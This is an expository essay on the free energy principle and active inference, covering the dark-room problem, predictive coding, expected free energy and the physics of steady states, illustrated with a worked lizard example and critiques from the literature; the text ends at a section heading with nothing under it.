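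The difference between the evidence and divergence objectives shows up in an example where the wanted distribution has two peaks, one broad and one narrow. An optimiser adjusted the means and variances of a predicted distribution that also had two components. Under the evidence objective, the predicted distribution collapsed into an extremely sharp spike at the highest point of the wanted one. Under the divergence objective, the two distributions became almost indistinguishable. When the wanted distribution is itself a sharp spike, the two objectives give the same result.

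Millidge and colleagues also connect the divergence objective to *probability matching*, a pattern seen in choice experiments. If one option is rewarded 90% of the time and another 10%, someone who wants the most reward should always choose the first, but many people choose the second about 10% of the time. An agent that minimises divergence will do the same if its desired distribution gives the two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it instead wants to be rewarded as often as possible, it will always choose the first. The explanation therefore depends on the desired distribution, which the experiments do not measure.

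Hafner and colleagues use separate symbols for a system's actual distribution and for a target distribution, which serves as both its model and its preferences. In their proposal, an agent minimises the divergence between the two, so it tries to receive inputs as often as the model predicts them. They contrast this with active inference, in which the agent aims for the inputs that are most probable under its model. They add that an active inference agent would settle on the single most probable input only if it had nothing left to learn, which is unlikely in a complex environment. Until then, it keeps exploring because gaining information is valuable.

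Some papers treat minimising divergence and minimising surprisal as the same aim. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, score a plan by the divergence of its likely outcomes from the desired ones, and describe this as "equivalently surprise or relative-entropy minimization". They then rewrite the score as expected utility plus the entropy of the outcomes, and use the entropy to explain why people like variety, more in chocolate bars than in cars, for example. But the two aims differ by exactly this entropy. An agent that minimised average surprisal would have no such taste for variety, so the explanation works only for an agent that minimises the divergence.

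Giving the lizard a model of whole sequences of readings helps it avoid the overshoot if the model predicts a pattern, such as warm days and cold nights, because constant warmth is then improbable. But if the model treats each reading as independent, the most probable, and therefore least surprising, sequence of 100 readings is 100 high ones. The model gives that sequence a probability of only about one in 12 trillion and predicts around 26 low readings.

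### The dark-room problem

The *dark-room problem* is the objection that if animals acted to lower surprisal, they would find a dark, quiet place and stay there, which they don't. *Cultivating creativity* discusses it as a possible limit on how much of behaviour can be explained by predictions and prior beliefs. Lundh (2026), in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that because dark rooms have limited appeal, perception and action must do more than reduce surprise.

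The best-known reply is in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which Friston, Thornton and Clark wrote as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma. If agents have no interpretation of their sensations, the probabilities are just the frequencies of the data, and the best way to lower surprise is to block out the senses or go to the least stimulating place available. If agents can have any interpretation at all, every behaviour is unsurprising under some interpretation, and the hypothesis becomes true by definition.

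Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. A dark room has a low H(s), the entropy of the sensations themselves. The free energy principle requires a low H(s | m), which also depends on the agent that predicts them. An agent that predicts a rich, stimulating environment will find a dark room surprising and leave. Schwartenbeck and colleagues give the same answer and call the problem a "misapprehension" about the meaning of surprise.

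Friston calls H(s | m) an entropy, but the reply works only if it is a cross-entropy. The entropy of the lizard's own predictions is 0.573 nats wherever it lives, so it could not give the lizard a reason to move. A place that is always cold would be a dark room for the lizard, with high readings only 10% of the time. The entropy of the readings there is 0.325 nats, the same as in a place that is always warm. But the cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal of the readings under the lizard's model, is 1.242 nats in the cold place and 0.406 in the warm one, so the lizard has a reason to leave the cold.

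The reply therefore assumes that p_m differs from the frequencies the animal meets in the dark room, and that the difference persists. If the lizard stayed in the cold and learned from its readings, its model would come to predict them, and its average surprisal would fall to 0.325 nats, below the 0.406 it would get by moving to the warm place with its old model. Some expectations must therefore stay fixed despite experience. Schwartenbeck and colleagues meet this requirement by treating an agent's goals as fixed prior beliefs that do not depend on sensory input, and suggest that natural selection could instil an aversion to dehydration in this form. Lundh quotes a similar requirement from the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, that an agent's model "cannot simply mimic external dynamics" and must also specify the conditions the agent needs to exist.

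Thornton doubts that such a reply has much content until someone explains how an agent gets its probabilities. He imagines four robots that film football matches and minimise surprise, each under different probabilities. A pink blob appears in a corner of the picture. The first robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, the second does nothing, and the third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that only one possible model has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it.

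Apart from ties like the one between the two lizards above, this answer holds if all the robots receive the same images. With p\* fixed, average F is lowest for a model whose predictions match the images. But robots that behave differently receive different images. A robot that faces a blank wall and predicts a blank wall has an average F of zero, lower than any robot that films the match. Selecting only for low average free energy would therefore favor dark-room agents again. Friston avoids this by adding that such agents can exist only where they can survive, as cave-dwelling animals do. Survival, not the comparison of free energies, then rules out the blank wall. Clark's related objection is that one must first specify a niche and a timescale, and that many different animals do well in the same woodland. Friston replies that one could rank woodland creatures by their average surprise,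 because "this is just the entropy of their sensory states over time". That entropy is H(s), which he had set aside to answer the dark-room objection, and an animal that slept its whole life in a burrow would rank very well by it.

Other replies rely on the prospect of gaining information. Lundh quotes Friston and co-authors as saying that anyone entering a dark room would first turn on the lights, because this resolves uncertainty. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits expected free energy with solving the problem, but its explanation is that humans do not expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, "although a bat might", which repeats the 2012 reply. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects the idea that agents leave because they are optimistic about what they will find outside, since an agent whose model made dark rooms its characteristic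 home would be just as optimistic about finding one. It argues that whether an agent leaves depends only on whether its model specifies dark rooms as characteristic.

Schwarz argues in *The lure of free energy* that these expectations cannot be taken from how often animals of a given kind occupy different states, because what is typical for a species differs from what its members seek. Many insects have thousands of offspring, and almost all of them die very young, but the young do not try to die. Mating can be extremely rare, and animals still seek it out. Schwarz adds that these frequencies cannot serve as the prior for perception either, because animals often meet situations that none of their kind has met before, and because experience changes an animal's prior but not the past frequencies of its species.

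The 2012 reply would fail if p_m were set equal to the individual's own long-run frequencies. A lizard that spent its whole life in the cold would then, by definition, have a model that predicted cold. Its average surprisal would be the entropy of its readings, 0.325 nats, and it would have no reason to leave.

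## First view: the organism carries a model of its world

The 2012 reply to the dark-room problem needs a model that can differ from the frequencies an animal encounters, and that continues to differ however long the animal encounters them. An obvious place for such a model is inside the animal. On this view, the brain, or whatever else controls the body, encodes p_m, and the animal uses it both to interpret its sensations and to choose what to do. The 2005 theory of the cortex places the model in the brain, and engineers who build machines on the principle likewise put the model inside the machine.

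### Why an organism would need a model

A lizard gets one reading at a time, and it can't tell from that reading how often lizards get it. Buckley and colleagues argue that the lizard therefore needs a substitute for the actual probability. F is a good candidate because it depends only on the reading, the belief and the model. If the lizard's nervous system encodes the belief and the model, the lizard has all the information it needs to calculate F and work out which changes would lower it.

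Encoding also makes the model a cause of behaviour. If the prior of 0.9 is a physical feature of the lizard, altering that feature should alter how the lizard treats a low reading, even if the weather and sensor stay the same. Two lizards on the same rock could disagree because their priors differ, and one of them could be wrong. A biologist could hope to find the difference by studying their nervous systems, without first recording where each lizard spends its life.

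This argument shows that an organism could compute F, but not that any organism does. Schwarz distinguishes the strong claim that the brain runs variational inference, adjusting q step by step to lower F, from the weak claim that the brain somehow gets close to the Bayesian posterior. Any method that gets close to the posterior also brings F close to its minimum, even if it works by drawing random samples and never calculates F. Evidence that an animal's estimates are nearly Bayesian therefore supports the weak claim but does not show whether the strong one is true.

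Even the weak claim does not guarantee an encoded model. The two-state lizard could store just two numbers, a 0.973 probability of warmth after a high reading and 0.692 after a low one. Its beliefs would be perfectly Bayesian, but it would contain no separate prior or likelihood. If winter lowered the prior probability of warmth to 0.5, a lizard that stored the prior separately could change that one number and use Bayes' rule to get both new posteriors, 0.8 and 0.2, while a lizard that stored only the posteriors would have to relearn each of them. So the best behavioural evidence for an encoded model is this kind of flexibility, and good performance in a stable environment is much weaker evidence.

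### From free energy to prediction error

The best-known proposal for how a brain could lower F uses Gaussian beliefs. Let the external state η be a temperature, and let the belief q be a bell curve with mean μ and variance ζ. The internal state μ is then the lizard's best estimate of the temperature. F is the average of −ln p_m(η, s) under the belief, minus the belief's entropy. If the curve is narrow, one can approximate the average from the value and curvature of −ln p_m(η, s) at η = μ. The variance that minimises F is the reciprocal of that curvature, and with this variance

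F ≈ −ln p_m(μ, s) − ½ ln(2πζ)

Buckley and colleagues call the first term the Laplace-encoded energy and treat it as a stand-in for F. What it looks like depends on the model. Suppose the lizard's model holds that temperatures vary around η₀ with variance v_η, and that the sensor reports the temperature plus noise of variance v_s. Both distributions are Gaussian, and the logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance, so

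−ln p_m(μ, s) = (s − μ)²/(2v_s) + (μ − η₀)²/(2v_η) + constant

The difference s − μ is a *sensory prediction error*, the gap between the actual reading and the one the lizard's estimate predicts. The difference μ − η₀ is the gap between the estimate and the prior expectation. Each squared error counts in proportion to its *precision*, the reciprocal of its variance, so a noisy sensor has less influence than a reliable one.

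Suppose the model's prior has a mean of 30 °C and a variance of 4, the sensor noise has a variance of 1, and the sensor reads 25 °C. If the lizard trusts the sensor completely and estimates 25, the weighted errors add up to 3.125. If it ignores the sensor and estimates 30, they add up to 12.5. The minimum is 2.5, at an estimate of 26, where a small sensory error with high precision balances a larger prior error with low precision. The approximation is exact here because the model is Gaussian throughout, so F equals the surprisal of the reading under the model, 4.22 nats. If the sensor's variance were also 4, the best estimate would be 27.5, halfway between the reading and the prior mean.

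To find the minimum, a nervous system would only have to change μ at a rate proportional to

(s − μ)/v_s − (μ − η₀)/v_η

until the two terms cancel. Each term is a subtraction and a weighting, which neurons could plausibly carry out, and this is why predictive coding appealed to neuroscientists. With many sensors and independent noise, each sensor contributes its own error and its own precision.

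F therefore becomes weighted prediction error under a particular model and a particular form of belief. The two-state lizard has a well-defined F but no prediction error to compute by subtraction, since its surroundings are either warm or cold. Finding neurons that signal errors would support the Gaussian scheme, and failing to find them would count against that scheme but not against F in general. Buckley and colleagues add that the equations of the hierarchical version can be rewritten to contain only predictions of sensory data and of the brain variables that encode those predictions. We then need not know which features of the environment the model is about. That makes the scheme easier to build, but it makes it somewhat less appealing to say that a brain models its world, because we cannot call a model false until we know what it describes.

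### When the model states what the animal wants

So far the lizard has only revised its estimate, which can't bring the errors below 2.5. If it walks into the sun until the sensor reads 30, its estimate can be 30 too, and both errors fall to zero. The model's expectation of 30 °C therefore works as a goal. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that such expectations in effect encode the organism's desires.

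The number η₀ now represents both how warm the lizard's surroundings usually are, as part of a model of the weather, and how warm the lizard should be, as a goal. These two uses conflict, and the conflict gets worse as the goal gets stronger, because a stronger goal pulls the lizard's estimate of the temperature closer to η₀. For example, cutting v_η from 4 to 0.25 makes the expectation sixteen times more precise. The rate at which the error falls as the reading rises, which drives the lizard to move, then increases from 1 to 4 per degree. But the estimated temperature also rises, from 26 to 29, while the sensor still reads 25.

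Schwarz illustrates the objection with a slice of pizza. On a simple reading of the theory, someone reaches for the slice because they assign a high internal probability to already eating it, and they act to make this true. But a person who believes the pizza is in their mouth cannot guide a hand to the plate. Efficient action requires keeping track of both where things are and where one wants them to be. Schwarz also asks where the false prediction comes from. It would be a remarkable coincidence if people's mistaken predictions were mostly of pleasant and useful things, so something else in the mind must supply the goals.

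One reply from advocates is that the word "belief" misleads. A contributor to the online discussion *I don't get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you for understanding* explains that in active inference a belief is just a probability distribution, and a goal is a probability distribution over future observations. A lizard can then have one distribution that puts the present temperature near 25 and another that puts the future temperature near 30. This avoids a contradiction, but only because there are now two distributions. Buckley and colleagues assume that expectations like the lizard's goal favour survival, and suggest that evolution may have supplied them. Natural selection is a reasonable source of goals, but it would be equally reasonable if the brain stored them as something other than probabilities.

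The more thorough reply keeps preferences out of the predictive model altogether. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues insist that the distribution of preferred observations is not the model's evidence, p_m(s), even though many papers write both as P(o). They trace the confusion to earlier work that equated the two. In 2019, for example, Parr and Friston compared an agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs, and identified those preferred outcomes with the evidence for a model. Champion and colleagues instead use a separate target distribution, as Hafner and colleagues did. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs, but gives them their own parameters and uses them to constrain planning.

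Schwarz proposes a similar fix, using one distribution for beliefs about the present and another for the goal, and calls the result "much more plausible, and much less revolutionary". It is less revolutionary because perception and action no longer lower the same quantity, but solve similar mathematical problems with different distributions.

Separating the two leaves open whether probabilities are a good way to represent preferences. In the comments on *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, one reader argues that any utility function can be turned into a probability distribution as long as it does not grow too fast. Each outcome's preferred probability is made proportional to the exponential of its utility, and the limit on growth ensures that the probabilities can add up to one. A preference of 0.9 for high readings and 0.1 for low ones then corresponds to a utility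 difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. Another reader objects that wanting an outcome does not mean wanting it a fixed share of the time. This objection holds for an agent that minimises the divergence between its outcomes and its preferences, since it will match the frequency of each outcome to its preferred probability. But an agent that minimises the average surprisal of its outcomes under its preferences is maximising expected utility, so the objection does not apply to it.

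### Scoring plans by expected free energy

F applies to readings the lizard already has, so it can't by itself rank plans. The neuroscientist Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, complains that the theory conflates two senses of "prediction": expecting the next signal and knowing what an action will cause. An animal can be good at expecting signals without knowing what its actions will cause. Planning requires that knowledge, and active inference supplies it with a model of what each plan would bring about and a score called *expected free energy*, G.

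Here π is a plan, q(η | π) represents the external states the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and q(s | π) represents the readings it predicts. The agent gets q(s | π) by averaging the model's likelihood, p_m(s | η), over the predicted states. Preferred readings have their own symbol, p_C(s), because they are not beliefs, the model's predictions or actual frequencies.

The definition of F averages over external states only. For a future reading one must also average over the readings the plan might bring. The usual derivation then replaces the model's joint probability, p_m(η, s), with q(η | s, π) × p_C(s), which is the belief the agent would hold after the reading, multiplied by the preferred probability of that reading:

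G(π) = E_q(η, s | π)[ln q(η | π) − ln q(η | s, π) − ln p_C(s)]

Bayes' rule, applied to the agent's own predictions, says that

q(η | π)/q(η | s, π) = q(s | π)/p_m(s | η)

Substituting the right-hand side and grouping the terms gives

G(π) = D_KL[q(s | π) ‖ p_C(s)] + E_q(η | π)[H[p_m(s | η)]]

The divergence, called *risk*, is high when the predicted readings differ from the preferred ones. The second term, *ambiguity*, is the average entropy of the reading given the external state. It is high when the plan leads to places where the sensor is unreliable.

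One can also group the terms of the original expression differently. The difference between ln q(η | s, π) and ln q(η | π) averages to the *expected information gain*, the amount by which the reading is expected to change the agent's belief. G is then the average surprisal of the predicted readings under the preferences, minus the expected information gain. A plan can score well by producing preferred readings or informative ones. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* describes this as combining Bayesian decision theory with the optimal design of experiments.

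Consider a lizard that prefers high readings, with p_C(high) = 0.9, and has two plans. It can crawl into some leaf litter that it knows to be warm, where its sensor has its usual faults and gives a high reading 80% of the time. Or it can climb a bare rock that has a 70% chance of being warm, where the sensor is exact. The scores in nats, rounded, are

| Plan | Predicted share of high readings | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Average surprisal under preferences | Information gain |
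|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf litter | 0.80 | 0.044 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0 |
| Bare rock | 0.70 | 0.154 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

The rock has the lower G, although the litter is certain to be warm and brings more high readings. A lizard that maximised expected utility would choose the litter. The lizard would learn something at the rock, however, and this lowers the rock's G by 0.611 nats. The lizard is planning only one step ahead, so it has no later choice in which to use what it learns. In ordinary decision theory, information also has value when planning covers several steps, but only to the extent that it improves later choices, whereas it lowers G even if it improves none.

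In practice the agent usually turns the scores into probabilities, making the probability of each plan proportional to exp(−dG). The designer or experimenter sets d, which is called the *inverse temperature* or precision. With d = 1 the lizard chooses the rock about 60% of the time, and with d = 10 about 98%.

### Four formulas and one justification

Papers on active inference use at least four expressions for expected free energy. Champion and colleagues asked whether all four follow from one definition, and whether anyone has justified that definition. The four are

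- risk over observations plus ambiguity, as in the example;
- average surprisal under preferences minus information gain;
- risk over states plus ambiguity, where the preferences are for external states such as warmth, instead of readings;
- an expected energy minus the entropy of the predicted states, which rewards plans that keep many states within reach.

One can derive the other versions from risk over observations. The information-gain version equals it, while the two versions that use preferences over states equal each other and form an upper bound on it. But Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification in the literature for starting there, only intuitive appeal. Starting from risk over states can be justified by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time. However, that definition recovers only the two versions with preferences over states.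 The other two are lower bounds on it, and reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the quantity above it falls. The information-gain version, which people most often cite to explain curiosity, is therefore not among those with a justification.

The derivations also require the preferences to use the same likelihood as the predictive model, which limits what an agent can prefer. Champion and colleagues take a sensor that identifies each of two states correctly 60% of the time, and an agent that prefers one of the readings with probability 0.8. To produce that preference, the preferred probabilities of the two states would have to be 2 and −1, which is impossible. The same problem arises with the lizard's usual sensor, because even constant warmth produces high readings only 80% of the time, so no preference between warm and cold can yield p_C(high) = 0.9. Champion and colleagues stress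 that working agents exist and can use either kind of preference, but it is difficult to move between the kinds or use both in one agent. They consider preferences over states safer. But if an agent learns its own states with a neural network, a designer may not be able to interpret any of them, and preferences over observations are then more practical.

Friston and colleagues tried in 2023 to derive expected free energy from physics instead. Champion and colleagues report that the argument applies to systems with almost no random fluctuations. In such systems, sensor readings reveal states exactly, the four formulas agree, and the ambiguity term is redundant. Friston and colleagues keep the term in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. For a noisy animal with a noisy sensor, then, the term that produces information-seeking is a modelling choice rather than a consequence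 of the physics.

### Can planning be ordinary inference after all?

Another way to restore unity is to write planning as the minimisation of F for an enlarged model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten and van de Laar, 2026) adds "epistemic priors" to the agent's model of the future. One makes a plan more probable the more uncertain its predicted states are, and another makes a state more probable the clearer the readings it gives. Minimising F for this model favours plans with low expected free energy, and a further complexity term penalises departures from the model's predictions. In the experiments, the added priors led agents to seek information. When the environment was random, choosing actions in response to events worked better than fixing a sequence in advance.

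The result shows that one can express planning by expected free energy as lowering F. But lowering F leads to information-seeking only if the model already contains priors that favour informative plans and states. These epistemic priors are unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) compares three versions of F over the same kind of belief. The plain version does not drive the agent to seek information, and neither does a version with a correction for over-optimism, which stops the agent from planning as if it could control chance events. The drive appears only with the epistemic priors. In a further variant, future actions cannot depend on future states or on the context that a cue would reveal, yet the priors still make the cue valuable to the agent. As with the lizard on the rock, the score rewards learning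 whether or not the agent can use what it learns.

Kenny instead plans without expected free energy. The usual derivation makes two approximations. It uses the belief from before the future reading in place of the belief after it, and it replaces the model's joint probability as described above. Kenny points out that together these make states and observations independent, so the information gain is zero. Yet the information gain is the main attraction of the final formula. With neither approximation, the expected value of F is the divergence of the predicted states from the model's, plus the entropy of the predicted observations.

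Kenny's alternative treats the future as one more set of hidden variables. The agent's beliefs about past states, future states and future observations form a single distribution, and standard mean-field updates bring it as close as possible to the agent's model of how the world unfolds. The divergence between the two is ordinary variational free energy for the past, and the divergence between predicted and modelled states for the future. The agent chooses the plan whose resulting states diverge least from the states it prefers. Because the objective is a single KL divergence, no mean-field update can increase it, a guarantee that expected free energy lacks.

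The choice of formula can change what the agent does. If the lizard has a preference of 0.9 for being warm, Kenny's divergence is 0.105 nats for the leaf litter and 0.154 for the rock, so the lizard chooses the litter. The expected value of F without the approximations is 0.606 for the litter and 0.765 for the rock, so the lizard again chooses the litter. Risk over states plus ambiguity is 0.606 for the litter and 0.154 for the rock, so the lizard chooses the rock. Kenny shows that lowering the divergence tends to increase information gain but isn't guaranteed to, and says that only experiments can settle whether the entropy term is useful. His method has a cleaner foundation than expected free energy, but this example suggests that it may produce a less curious agent.

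### A rival without preferences

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares active inference with the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent has no preferences and tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. Death would end that variety, so the agent avoids it without being given survival as a goal.

The test was a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored up to fifteen, and an agent that reached zero died. Food came and went at random. An agent standing at a source could tell whether it held food, but readings from anywhere else were random. The active inference agent's preference distribution assigned the same probability to every combination of place and energy, except those with zero energy, which had a much lower probability. Both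 agents used the same rule to update their beliefs about the food.

The maximum occupancy agent wandered between the two sources when its energy was high and headed for food when its energy fell to about fifteen or below. The active inference agent settled near one source when it reliably took the best-scoring action. As its inverse temperature d rose from 0.5 to 10, the entropy of the places it visited fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats and it survived longer. The two agents were most comparable at d = 0.8, where they chose actions with similar randomness and lived about equally long. There the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. The active inference agent made fewer trips than the maximum occupancy agent at every setting of d.

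The result counts against the idea that expected free energy makes agents explorers. An agent that favours low ambiguity is drawn to places where its readings are reliable, and on this grid those places also had the food. But the comparison depends on the grid and on the preferences the experimenters chose. A different preference distribution could reward visits to both corners, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that the value given to death affects how cautious the active inference agent is. They also expect it to explore more widely in environments with something to learn in many places. They cite Alex Kiefer's argument that the main difference between the two theories is that the requirement to stay alive is explicit in active inference but only implicit in the maximum occupancy principle. If he is right, an animal that reliably avoids death need not encode a preference for staying alive.

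### Agents whose designers write the model

An engineered agent's p_m is written in its program, where one can change a prior and see how the agent's behavior changes. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) explains that the practitioner must specify both a likelihood and a prior, and that the choice of likelihood reflects the practitioner's assumptions about how the data arise. The designer also multiplies preferences and epistemic priors into the agent's model of the future as further factors.

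Such an agent also shows why p_m and p\* need different symbols. de Vries distinguishes the joint steady-state density of the robot and its environment from the robot's generative model of that environment. A robot with a bad map still settles into some long-run pattern of bumping into walls that its map does not predict.

The paper offers active inference as a basis for robots that must act in real time, illustrated with a football team, and presents no benchmark comparisons. It argues that F is a better measure of a model than surprisal because F also includes the resources used in inference. An engineer might rightly prefer a model with a surprisal of 1.2 nats and an evidence bound of 0.1 to one with a surprisal of 1.0 and a bound of 0.5, but the bound measures how wrong the inference is, not the resources it uses. A robot could reduce the bound to zero with a calculation that drained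 its battery, and F would not include the energy used.

These machines prove that a physical system can carry a generative model and act on it, but they do not show that a lizard does. De Vries says that the dynamics of a system do not force us to read its internal states as beliefs, and that more than one mapping from internal states to beliefs is possible. The designer of a synthetic agent decides which mapping is correct, but a lizard has no designer, so the evidence has to come from its anatomy, its physiology and its behaviour when conditions change.

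Some people think agents whose goals are distributions would be safer. In an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a defender of the free energy principle proposed replacing reward, which an agent might pursue by drastic means, with an observed distribution of acceptable conduct. Developers would record how people act in some area and what results, then train an agent to reproduce the frequencies of both. To improve on human results, they would shift the distribution of outcomes slightly, keep the distribution of actions the same, and train again. The proposer conceded that this restriction might put some outcomes out of reach. Byrnes favoured the aim of AI that follows human norms but doubted that anyone could collect the distribution. Many human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and a recording cannot easily distinguish a deliberate movement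 from a jostle. The data would also lack the outcomes people most want from advanced AI, such as new inventions. He also argued that preventing wishful thinking requires keeping desires and beliefs separate and updating them differently, whereas the free energy principle tends to merge them.

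## Second view: the system's long-run behaviour is its model

On the second view, a lizard's model is the long-run behaviour of the lizard and its surroundings together, that is, how often each combination of outside temperature, skin reading, muscle activity and brain activity actually occurs. In symbols, p_m is p\*. A designer puts the model into an engineered agent's program, but nobody put one into the lizard, and this view doesn't require finding one in its brain. The argument for the view comes from physics, and Friston has revised it several times since he set it out in 2013.

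### From random motion to a steady state

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, start from an equation that physicists also use to derive much of quantum, statistical and classical mechanics:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x stands for all the states of the system and its surroundings. The *flow*, f(x), is the average rate at which they change, and ω is random Gaussian noise of strength Γ (its covariance is 2Γ).

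Suppose a lizard's body temperature, considered by itself, returns towards 30 °C at a rate of 0.5 °C per minute for every degree of difference, so that f(x) = −0.5(x − 30), and suppose Γ is 1. If we followed a thousand such lizards, the jostling would spread their temperatures out and the flow would pull them back together. Eventually the two would balance, and the temperatures would form a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a variance of 2. This curve, the steady-state density p\*, would stay the same even though each lizard's temperature kept changing. Friston and colleagues reason that if a thing exists for some period, the probabilities of its states must stay the same for that period, but they do not prove that real things have a steady-state density.

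Once there is a steady-state density, one can write the flow in terms of it. Let ℑ(x) = −ln p\*(x) be the surprisal of a state under the actual distribution. Then

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x)

where ∇ℑ is the slope of the surprisal. (A correction term appears if Q varies from state to state.) The part with Γ is the *dissipative* flow, which runs downhill towards more probable states. At 34 °C the surprisal of the lizard's temperature rises by 2 nats per degree, so the dissipative flow is −2 °C per minute, the same as the original equation gives. This part of the flow offsets the spreading that the jostling causes.

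The part with Q is the *solenoidal*, or circulating, flow. Because Q is an antisymmetric matrix, this flow runs at right angles to the slope, along contours of equal surprisal. It needs at least two states, such as body temperature and hunger, which might rise and fall in turn through a daily cycle. The 2022 paper compares circulation to stirring coffee, which helps sugar to spread. Circulation also makes the steady state a nonequilibrium one, since a film of the cycle played backwards would look different. When the jostling is weak, circulation dominates, and Friston and colleagues associate this case with living things and their rhythms.

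The decomposition rewrites the flow without adding a new force. 30 °C is a probable temperature for the lizard because its temperature keeps returning there, and the probability doesn't cause the return.

### Leaving out the external states

We can divide x into external (η), sensory (s), active (a) and internal (μ) states. Internal and active states respond only to each other and to sensory states, so their flow cannot depend on η. But the rewritten flow contains the slope of ℑ(η, s, a, μ), which includes η. In 2013 Friston pointed out the apparent paradox that the inside of the system moves as if it knew where it was in a space of external states that are hidden from it.

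Averaging removes the paradox. Because the flow of internal and active states is the same for every η, averaging it over η leaves it unchanged. The average slope of the joint surprisal, meanwhile, is the slope of the surprisal of the remaining states:

E_p\*(η | s, a, μ)[∇ℑ(η, s, a, μ)] = ∇ℑ(s, a, μ)

where ∇ is now the slope with respect to a and μ only. The flow of those states is therefore

f(s, a, μ) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(s, a, μ)

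using only the parts of Q and Γ that concern them. The external state no longer appears. It still has an indirect effect, because p\*(s, a, μ) adds up the probabilities of every external state that could accompany s, a and μ.

This step requires that no circulation link the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* states this condition, which early versions left implicit, and limits the principle to boundaries that arise because some states do not influence others. A boundary in the probabilities alone is not enough. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) notes that the steady-state density can have a Markov blanket even when internal and external states influence each other.

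### How an internal state comes to encode a belief

Beliefs enter the argument through a correlation between the inside and the outside. Suppose the numbers in the lizard's model from the previous section are now long-run facts about where it lives and how its skin works. Outside temperatures vary around 30 °C with a variance of 4, and the skin reading adds noise with a variance of 1. Suppose also that a neuron fires 20 times a second on average when the reading is 30 °C, with two more firings a second for each degree above that and two fewer for each degree below. Its rate varies around this average with a variance of 4. Given the reading, neither the neuron nor the lizard's muscles carry any further information about the outside temperature.

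When the reading is 25 °C, the expected firing rate is 10, and the outside temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 26 and a variance of 0.8. When the reading is 30 °C, the expected rate is 20 and the mean outside temperature is 30. We can therefore pair each expected firing rate with a distribution of outside temperatures. On the second view, that distribution is the belief, q, and the expected internal state encodes it.

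Ramstead and colleagues use the term *synchronisation map* for the function from the most likely internal state to the most likely external state. It exists only if different boundary states come with different expected internal states. With two sensors and one neuron, many pairs of readings would give the same expected firing rate but different distributions of outside temperature, so the rate would not determine a single belief. Friston and colleagues therefore say that the straightforward version applies to systems with more internal states than sensory states.

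The correlation between the neuron and the weather is a fact about the lizard, but calling the matching distribution a belief is a definition, which Friston and colleagues say they introduce "stipulatively". The same definition would also give the weather beliefs about the lizard's neurons. They note that the boundary treats its two sides alike, so one could swap the labels and describe the external states as tracking the internal ones.

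### What happens to the free energy

To calculate F we also need a generative model. The second view already has a joint distribution over external states and everything else, p\*, and declares it to be the model. Free energy becomes

F(s, a, μ) = −ln p\*(s, a, μ) + D_KL[q(η) ‖ p\*(η | s, a, μ)]

Unlike in the earlier F, the probabilities here are actual frequencies, and the "observation" includes the system's active and internal states as well as its sensory ones.

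The average of F over the actual world had three parts: an entropy, the divergence of the actual observations from the model's predictions, and the average evidence bound. Setting p_m equal to p\* makes the divergence zero. If q is also defined as p\*(η | b), where b is the blanket state, the evidence bound is zero as well, because the blanket condition means that μ carries no information about η beyond what b carries. The average of F then equals the entropy of the system's own states, as Friston and colleagues find.

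The model can therefore never be wrong about the world in general, though a belief can be wrong on a particular day. If the reading is 25 °C and it is 23 °C outside, a belief centred on 26 is three degrees too high. But over all the days with that reading, the outside temperature averages 26. This view rules out the earlier lizard, which took a low reading as a sign of warmth in a place where low readings usually meant cold. Its belief in warmth after a low reading would be 0.31 by definition, even if it always behaved as though its surroundings were warm.

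Setting the evidence bound to zero also changes what it means to lower free energy. When the lizard carried a model, perception lowered F by shrinking the evidence bound and could not affect the surprisal. Here the bound is always zero, so only the surprisal can fall. Suppose the reading suddenly drops from 30 to 25 °C while the neuron is still firing 20 times a second. That combination of reading and rate is rare, and it has 12.5 nats more surprisal than the same reading with a rate of 10. As the rate falls towards 10, so do the surprisal and F. But the belief depends on the expected rate, so by definition it moved to 26 °C as soon as the reading changed, before the neuron's firing had slowed.

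Friston and colleagues acknowledge this difference from ordinary variational inference, and ask whether the language of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They answer by comparing the equations with those of a *Bayesian filter*, a method engineers use to track something hidden, such as an aircraft's position, from a noisy signal. Under certain approximations, the most likely course of the internal states obeys the same equations as such a filter. This connects the physics to a working method of inference. But the filter's model is correct because it is p\*, so the comparison, like the rest of the argument, depends on identifying the system's model with p\*.

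### The free energy lemma in 2013 and since 2019

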